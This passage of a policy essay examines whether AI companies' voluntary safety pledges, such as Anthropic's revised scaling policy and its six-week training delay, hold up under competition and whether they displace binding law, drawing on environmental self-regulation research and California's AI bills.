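Hubinger was right that other companies would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and nine more companies did so after the Seoul summit. California, New York and the EU also built on the idea, and now require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These requirements are some evidence for Christiano's prediction about regulation, although a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than the hard limits on scaling that Hubinger had in mind.

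Campos predicted more accurately whether the promises would get stricter. Anthropic never set out ASL-4 in detail, and version 3.0 dropped the plan to define higher levels in advance. A reader who returned to Hubinger's post in early 2025 had already noticed the missing level and doubted that 80% of companies would have reasonable policies in time. Hubinger answered that his plan had always depended on government stepping in. That matches what he wrote, but it means the voluntary stage was never likely to hold for long by itself.

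Version 3.0 also resembles what Campos had asked for. He wanted companies to admit that their own policies were insufficient, publish a separate account of what would be sufficient, and promise to follow that account if all their major competitors did so under reliable enforcement. Anthropic now largely does the first two and makes a looser version of the promise.

Christiano has since moved towards a pause. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he predicted that AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This fits his 2023 view that, without better protections, the question was when to pause rather than whether to.

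### From calls for a slowdown to a six-week delay

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had quit because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged in the following days, helped by calls for a slowdown from the chief executives of frontier companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking for one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call.

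Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development. Third, the US would try to coordinate with China. The first step was the only one a company could take alone. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

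There is less to report about the other companies. OpenAI, Google and xAI joined Anthropic in signing the White House accord at the end of September, which is the clearest public step Google and xAI have taken. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the time of the calls. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote, without giving a source, that safety problems had since slowed OpenAI by about six weeks. Even if this is true, a delay that OpenAI was forced into doesn't show that it kept a promise. Endorsing a general slowdown demands little of a company, since it doesn't have to do anything until its rivals agree.

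On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei was prepared to extend it.

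He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei proposed that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost by delaying. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators might be able to settle the question if they're free to publish what they find. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors didn't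 expect a large loss.

### Why six weeks might buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to anchor the model to their estimate of how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from the speed-up, so that 1.5 times counts as 0.5. They work out how quickly this number doubles and extrapolate to the point where a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI. From there, the model projects when AI will automate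 the rest of AI research, and later most other office work.

In this model, a training delay matters little because research continues. Anthropic's staff can still use the existing models and keep improving their methods, so they mainly lose the extra help the new model would have given them. For example, if the new model would make research 6% faster, they would lose about 2.5 days of progress by going without it for 42 days. The 6% is an invented number to illustrate the logic, and this is not the group's calculation. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the true delay.

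The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because each model arrives later and delays the next. Lifland projects that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model further ahead and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These figures are all medians or single estimates from a model with very uncertain inputs.

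Even the larger figures are small next to Amodei's own goal. As Gould and Bostock point out, he had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The forecasters also don't think there is much time. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI to match top human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), after reading about the 14 days, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

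However, the estimate of two to three days covers only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the next model could be safer even if it arrives almost as soon. The estimate also leaves out any effect on what rivals and legislators do next. Lifland does see some value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

The signalling value could easily be larger than the direct effect. Lifland projects that a 60- to 90-day wait covering every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (roughly 105 to 150 days). If Anthropic's example raised the chance of such a rule by only two percentage points, the expected gain would be two to three days of delay, about the same as the direct effect of the training delay. If the example persuaded legislators that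 companies were already handling the problem, and the chance of a rule fell by two points, the loss would cancel the direct effect.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, twelve days before Amodei's announcement, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, attacked Anthropic's reputation by publishing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Anthropic first sold shares to the public the next day. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

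The signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its safety image to court investors, staff and the public. In the press release, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the organisers said that the company's conduct did not match this image and that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The pledge to pause did weaken, but Anthropic announced the February revision in a long post that gave its reasons, so "quietly" is unfair.

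The signers disagree about much else. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears that AI will cause human extinction, also signed. Some signers run AI companies. The list is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic's claim to be different, but they wouldn't agree on what it should do instead.

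Amodei offered a reply of sorts in his essay, conceding that Anthropic had made many mistakes but writing that it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He described its strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", as showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market forces spread them. He denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

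Amodei also acknowledged that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that by leading it speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that other companies copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place. Both accept that Anthropic's success speeds up the race, but they disagree about whether its influence on other companies makes up for that.

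### Why competition erodes unilateral promises

A promise to pause gets more expensive as it comes due. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company in 2023 sees a one-in-five chance of having to pause, at a cost of $1 billion. The promise has an expected cost of $200 million, and the company gets goodwill and eager recruits immediately. Three years later, its model reaches the threshold. The company has grown, so a pause would now cost $10 billion, and it already has many of the benefits. It will keep the promise only if it cares enough about safety, or if breaking the promise would cost at least as much as pausing. Hubinger was right that companies commit more readily to future sacrifices, but the delay also makes those commitments fragile.

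Competition makes a safety promise even harder to keep. A company that pauses bears the losses alone, while everyone shares whatever safety the pause produces, which may be little if others carry on. The remedy depends on what the companies want. If each would willingly slow down provided the others did, they mainly need a reliable way to check on one another. But if each would rather race ahead while the others slow down, someone also has to impose penalties.

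Anthropic's new policy fits the more hopeful case. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to delay if necessary to match their safety. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. Amodei describes roughly this kind of race, with US companies rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it often won't know enough to tell whether the conditions apply.

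The November delay shows that unilateral restraint is possible despite competition. Anthropic slowed down a little when its own policy probably didn't require it to, but it chose the length of the delay itself and can choose differently next time.

### What a revised promise still does

A promise that a company later withdraws can still have done some good. Anthropic built its ASL-3 filters partly because it had said it would, and it kept them after revising its commitments. Before the revision, other companies had copied the framework and legislators had borrowed from it. Withdrawing the promise doesn't undo any of this, although it may make the next company less willing to make one.

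Writing the promise down also made the retreat visible, because critics could compare the February text with the earlier one. They couldn't have done this with a company that had only expressed good intentions. Anthropic has since revised the policy at least three more times, in April and May 2026, and published a marked-up copy of the changes each time. Under version 3.0, it must also explain publicly why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it relies on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund see real value in this, but they point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, since it has to seek outside review only under narrow conditions.

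Openness in 2026 doesn't make up for any false reassurance before then. For more than two years, many people believed that a leading AI company would stop if it couldn't make its models safe. Some may have joined or trusted Anthropic for that reason, and legislators who shared that belief had less reason to write the same rule into law.

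## Can self-regulation keep binding law away?

Companies can sometimes avoid a law by voluntarily doing part of what it would require. More than two decades ago, economists studying pollution worked out how this could happen, and they were less hostile to self-regulation than many of its critics. People may be no worse off without the law if they know what companies have actually done, but they can lose a great deal if they overestimate what companies have done. Opponents of new AI bills have cited existing pledges since at least 2024, but there is little sign that this decided the outcome of any bill.

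### How voluntary effort can stop a campaign

The people who would benefit from a law usually have to organise, raise money and lobby to get it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model based on the cost of doing so. Companies first choose how much harm to remove voluntarily. The public then decides whether to pay the cost of organising, and the two sides fight over a law only if the public organises.

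Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would remove harm worth 100 to the public, and that organising to get it costs 40 and always succeeds. If companies do nothing, the public organises and gains 60 after costs. If companies first voluntarily remove harm worth 65, a law could add only 35, which is less than the 40 it would cost to organise. The public therefore doesn't organise and gains 65, five more than if companies had done nothing.

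The companies gain too, because they don't have to fight a campaign or remove the last 35, which is often the most expensive part. They could even stop at 60. A law would then add 40, exactly what a campaign costs, so the public would end up with 60 whether or not it campaigned. If the companies offered any less, a campaign would be worthwhile again. So while the public can see what companies have done, it never does worse than it would have by campaigning.

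In the model, companies keep the public out of politics by making it better off. This is an unusual kind of deterrence, because a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market normally tries to make the competitor's prospects worse.

The earlier net-effect formula would count this case as a loss of 35 because it leaves out the cost of campaigning. How much that cost matters for AI depends on the size of the danger. If organising cost only 1 instead of 40, companies would have to remove 99 to stop the campaign. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is in roughly this position, and a modest pledge shouldn't satisfy them. But most people don't follow AI policy closely, and anyone who campaigns bears the cost personally while everybody shares the benefit. The public may therefore give up much sooner than the stakes justify.

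### When the public is wrong about what companies have done

Now suppose companies remove only 10, but the public believes they have removed 65. The public still stays at home, because it thinks a law would add only 35. It gets 10 instead of the 60 it could have had. The companies prefer this to honestly removing 60, because removing 10 is much cheaper.

The argument against performative pledges therefore depends on misperception. A weak pledge does no damage in this model if everyone recognises that it's weak, because people who know the true figure is 10 can see that a law would add 90. To show harm, a critic needs evidence that people overestimate what a pledge achieves and that they would have pushed for a law if they had known better. (Experiments on citizens and officials bear on this directly.)

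Suppose people can't tell a pledge that removes 65 from a fake one, and think that one pledge in five is fake. They then expect a law to add 46 (four-fifths of 35 plus one-fifth of 90), so they campaign for it. Their scepticism protects them from fake pledges, but a company that really did remove 65 also faces the campaign, so it has less reason to make the effort. Independent checks would help both that company and the public.

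The example also depends on the voluntary effort lasting. A chemical company that has installed a filter on a chimney is unlikely to remove it when the protests end. An AI company can rewrite a safety policy much more easily, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and campaigners may have moved on to other issues by the time it does.

A pledge could also lower the cost of campaigning, for example by giving campaigners a published standard to hold companies to. If a pledge removes only 10 but cuts the cost of organising from 40 to 20, the public campaigns and ends up with a net 80 instead of 60. This is the stepping-stone effect in the same model, and the model does not determine which effect will be larger.

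Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in the membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their releases. This is good evidence that companies respond to political pressure before any law exists. For the displacement argument to hold, the reductions must also have kept laws from passing.

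### How the threat of a law affects what companies offer

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997, published in 1998 as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*) examines bargaining between companies and a regulator when the legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. They found that with a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, but how much clean-up it requires depends on how likely the law is.

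For example, suppose again that a law would remove harm worth 100. The company's costs rise steeply as it removes more harm, so removing all 100 costs it 50, while removing half costs only 12.5. If the chance of a law is 25%, the company expects to lose 12.5 without a deal, so it will agree to remove up to 50. The regulator expects 25 to be removed without a deal, so it will accept any deal that removes more. They should settle between 25 and 50, depending on who bargains better. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of a law.

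| Chance of a law without a deal | Least the regulator would accept | Most the company would offer |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 20 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 64% | 64 | 80 |
| 81% | 81 | 90 |

A company that sees little threat of legislation will offer only a weak pledge. People who want a stronger pledge may therefore do best to campaign for a law, even if they expect it to fail. This also means that weak pledges are most likely when legislation already looks hopeless, so when no law follows a weak pledge, it is hard to tell whether the pledge was the cause.

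*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers agreements in which the government offers companies publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Lyon suggests that governments may fall back on these agreements when political opposition makes a stronger measure, such as a pollution tax, impossible, whereas earlier economists had treated them as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. An observer who saw a weak agreement and no tax might conclude that the agreement had displaced the tax, when political opposition had already ruled it out.

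Bargaining gets harder with several companies, because each would like the others to do the work. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. But in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000), a group of companies still takes part when the whole industry faces a tax for missing a shared target, while the rest benefit without contributing. On this account, uneven effort among AI companies doesn't necessarily mean that self-regulation has failed, although it does mean that self-regulation depends heavily on the few that make the effort.

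### What happened in the chemical industry

The most closely studied case is Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association created in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people earlier in the decade, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required all its members to join the programme, which set out more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours.

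The practices described what companies should do, but not how much they should achieve. Each company set its own targets, much as AI companies later set their own risk thresholds. Each also assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but for at least the first several years it never did.

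King and Lenox (2000) write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had long aimed to protect the industry from outside intervention. They tested whether the programme had reduced pollution, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. US law required these facilities to report their toxic chemical releases. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

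Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because that method relies on the few companies that joined late or left early. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made pollution worse, but more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

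Emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half over the decade. The rate of improvement rose after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. If so, the programme could have caused the kind of misperception that does harm in the economic model.

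In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out two problems with this study. Companies that join may differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. The figures on changes in output were also unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

To deal with the first problem, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That makes it cheaper for the whole company to meet Responsible Care's standards, but it doesn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the plants don't share clean-up technology, the researchers can use such pressure to separate the effect of membership from the effect of being the kind of company that joins.

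*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reports worse results for the programme than the original study did. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. Their working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution relative to plant size, had found increases of 7–9% in several versions of the analysis and no significant change on average in others. The exact size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but none of these studies found that members on average reduced pollution more than comparable companies did.

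*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, found nearly the opposite for accidents. Membership reduced them by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, still worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

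Responsible Care may have prevented accidents because companies had their own reasons to prevent them. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and put its name in the news, whereas other people bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If this explanation is right, AI pledges should work best against failures that quickly embarrass the developer or cost it money, and less well against risks that fall mainly on other people or stay hidden for years. An AI disaster could be of either kind, so this evidence only weakly supports the case for pledges.

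### Do audits or enforcement make the difference?

King and Lenox thought independent checks might fix the programme. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, as its defenders told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required all members to have outside certification.

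Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed small benefits, but their results are worrying for anyone who expects audits alone to make weak AI commitments work.

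Audits may need someone with the power to act on their findings. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave its assessments of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had few companies and little economic competition, whereas the few companies in frontier AI compete intensely.

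Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) offers broader evidence from US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records, which most need to improve, were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

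Short and Toffel also found that facilities were better at keeping their promises when they had made them without an explicit threat of penalties. This is compatible with Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a stronger threat produces a better deal. The model covers what companies agree to do, while Short and Toffel measured whether facilities did it. A threat may persuade a reluctant company to sign a demanding promise that it then tries to avoid keeping, and only inspection would show whether the company kept it.

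### AI pledges as an argument against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, with civil penalties for violations. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many industry associations opposed it, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

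One argument against the bill relied directly on the companies' pledges. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written on behalf of a coalition of business groups and dated 23 August, urged legislators to vote no. It called for a national approach to AI and said that many of the coalition's members had joined the White House pledges for this reason. This apparently implied that a national approach had already begun and California didn't need its own, but the White House pledges were not a national law.

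Other opponents, including the technology trade group TechNet, cited federal action rather than the companies' own promises. The Nation (2024) reported their claim that AI safety was already "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". They wanted California to wait for national standards, although Republicans had promised to reverse the executive order meant to produce them.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, objected that the bill would make companies follow voluntary guidance while the science of AI safety was still in its infancy, according to CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service. This objection is more serious, because writing an experimental practice into law could lock in a bad version of it. But that is as much a reason to write a flexible law as to have none.

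Wiener used the companies' pledges to argue for binding law. When OpenAI wrote to him on 21 August opposing California's AI safety bill, he replied that it asked large AI labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to TechYes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that he also said OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. OpenAI said that AI rules should come from the federal government and that a state law could drive talent away.

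A company's voluntary promise can be used to argue for or against a law that requires the same thing. Opponents can say the law is unnecessary because companies already do what it requires. Supporters can reply that complying will therefore cost companies little, and that the law will still bind them if they withdraw their promises. The supporters seem to have the better argument about testing. Their argument is weaker for the civil penalties, because no company had volunteered to pay those.

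### Did the pledges change the outcome?

The Chamber's letter is weak evidence that the pledges had any effect on SB 1047, because its members had many other reasons to oppose the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta said the bill would deter innovation and Google said it would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders objected that the bill's language was vague. All of them would probably have opposed the bill even without the White House commitments.

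The legislature also passed SB 1047 after the Chamber had made its argument. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their use. He may have trusted the companies more because of their pledges without saying so.

In 2025, Wiener returned with SB 53. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) introduces the bill by recalling the failure of SB 1047. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by either signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or making a safety agreement with the relevant US federal agency. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it helps companies show that they comply with binding EU law.

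This was a more ambitious use of voluntary commitments than the Chamber's, because signing one would have counted as obeying the state's law. It's also less clearly a case of a weak measure replacing a strong one, since a statute backs the European code. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month. If earlier pledges did help defeat SB 1047, they delayed a California law by a year and perhaps narrowed it, but they didn't prevent one.

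Wiener doesn't seem to regard every voluntary agreement as a threat to legislation. In 2026 he and other state legislators who had written AI safety laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with independent verification. In the announcement, his office stressed that the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action. A lobbyist could still cite the agreement against a later bill, but legislators could easily respond by pointing to that statement.

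The California record makes it hard to believe that pledges reliably block laws, but it can't rule out a smaller effect, which could still matter. In the earlier net-effect example, a pledge lost all its value if it lowered the chance of a strong law from 30% to 26.3%. Nobody could detect a change that small from two bills and a few lobbying letters. It would be much better evidence if a legislator backed a bill, dropped it after companies signed a pledge, and gave the pledge as the reason.

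## Do modest measures weaken public support for strong ones?

Modest measures sometimes weaken public support for strong ones. When the modest measure is a company's promise, the effect on ordinary voters is usually small, and in some experiments support rose instead. The largest losses come from experiments on a carbon tax, which is not much like an AI law. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI pledges. The most cited historical case, the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing, suggests a separate danger that people keep their opinions but stop campaigning.

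### Experiments on companies' promises

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which reports experiments on voters, government officials, and activists recruited with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. Participants learned about voluntary environmental programmes and said how much they wanted the government to regulate. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

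This last result matters for AI because, unlike a single company's safety framework, the White House commitments of July 2023 covered most of the leading US developers. A casual news reader could easily have thought that the whole industry had signed up. The results for activists and officials matter even more, because a bill can fail when its campaigners and sponsors lose interest, even if public opinion hasn't changed.

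Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the US population. In the first, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste, then asked everyone about bills that would put a refundable deposit on bottles. Hearing about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bills. It made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but it didn't make the company better at persuading people to support or oppose a bill.

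In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make displacement as likely as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. They described Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these chemicals, added praise from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave every participant some arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

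Two opposite reactions seem to lie behind that small change. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so were less supportive of regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to fight a new rule, and people who thought that were more supportive. If the same happens with AI, the net effect of a pledge may depend on what companies do next. If a company signed a pledge and then lobbied against a bill, people would no longer think it was unlikely to fight regulation, but they would still think the problem was being fixed.

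Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry test from the earlier study and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who correctly understood what they were told about the companies, support fell by less than two points out of 100, a marginally significant drop. For the general public, a very small effect now looks more likely than a large one. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on activists and officials, so there is little other evidence for the original result in those groups.

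A company's announcement that it is adopting a practice can also increase support for a law requiring it. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found this effect in two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, though it depended on people's politics. Perhaps some people who would ignore an environmental group take the idea more seriously when a large company adopts it.

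Some evidence does support displacement. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) studied the question using a Swiss referendum on how to regulate Swiss companies' conduct abroad, and concluded that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for such regulation. Whether displacement happens depends on the issue and on what the companies offer.

### The carbon tax experiments

Much larger effects appeared in six experiments from 2019 that paired a carbon tax with a milder measure. Participants imagined they were policymakers and read about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them. Under the nudge, power companies would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Some participants could choose only between the tax and nothing. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they didn't have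 to give up the tax to get the nudge.

The table shows how many people supported the tax in several versions of the experiment. In the last row, everyone considered both policies, and only the order varied.

| Version | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge available, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with a larger sample | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
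| Costs emphasised, in a later sample | 45% | 26% |
| Costs emphasised, but the nudge concerns pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

Neither of the two repeats was statistically significant on its own, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. The policy graduates gave up on the tax about as readily as everyone else, which is worrying because just over half of them had held jobs that influenced public policy.

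Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, though it is far less effective. In the final experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. Support for the nudge barely changed, at 79% compared with 82%.

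This is probably the most useful result in the literature for anyone dealing with weak AI pledges. It fits the economic model in which a pledge does harm only if the public overestimates it, and it suggests that supporters can describe a small measure honestly without losing support for it. However, people in the study saw the correction just before they chose, while in politics they may hear a correction once and the reassuring version many times.

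Displacement may also involve wishful thinking, since the nudge reduced support for the tax even among participants who knew that the tax would achieve more. The researchers suspected that people were looking for a way to avoid the cost of the tax. Consistent with this, support for the carbon tax rose to 73% when people were told that the revenue could reduce other taxes. But that message might have made the tax more popular even if nobody had mentioned a nudge. And when the researchers emphasised the costs of the tax, support fell sharply, but the nudge still lowered it by about the same amount, roughly eight percentage points.

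If cost does matter, modest measures should weaken support for strong AI laws less than they weaken support for a carbon tax, because companies would pay most of the visible cost of safety testing. Stricter rules could change that. A long pause in AI development, for example, might delay medicines or products that people want, which would make a painless alternative more attractive.

### Energy saving and green investment

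Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, studied people's own efforts instead of a company's. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, the Japanese government encouraged households to save electricity. Werfel surveyed more than 14,000 people, according to Scientific American, and asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy. Those who reported their efforts were then less likely to support a carbon tax. Werfel told Stanford News (2017) that people who felt they had done enough "said that the government shouldn't make them do more". The effect appeared across the political spectrum.

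*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022) reported a similar effect in the agricultural sector. But both studies are a poor match for AI pledges. People who have spent a summer without air conditioning may reasonably feel that they have done their share, but they are unlikely to feel that way because OpenAI tested a model.

Across many studies of environmental behaviour, the average effect is close to zero. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined experiments on whether encouraging one green action changes people's other actions and views. The average effect on support for policy was −0.01 standard deviations, which is too small to matter. A later meta-analysis of 38 studies also found strong evidence that encouraging one green action doesn't change what people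 do elsewhere. These results make it hard to argue that small steps generally reduce people's willingness to support bigger ones, although an average of zero can conceal real effects in both directions.

Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) ran one of the most realistic tests in the weeks before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. They offered some of a representative sample of 2,051 people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured how people intended to vote and how much they donated to political causes. The offer didn't reduce support for the law. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), the published version, reports similar results from a repeat in Britain, and the estimates from the two countries pointed to a modest increase in support. The Swiss participants faced a real vote, which makes this evidence more persuasive than asking people to imagine that they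 are policymakers.

How people present a small measure may also matter. Raimi (2021) reviewed this evidence in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and recommended describing small actions as steps towards a larger goal. For an AI pledge, that would mean saying at the signing which law should follow it.

### What is known about AI

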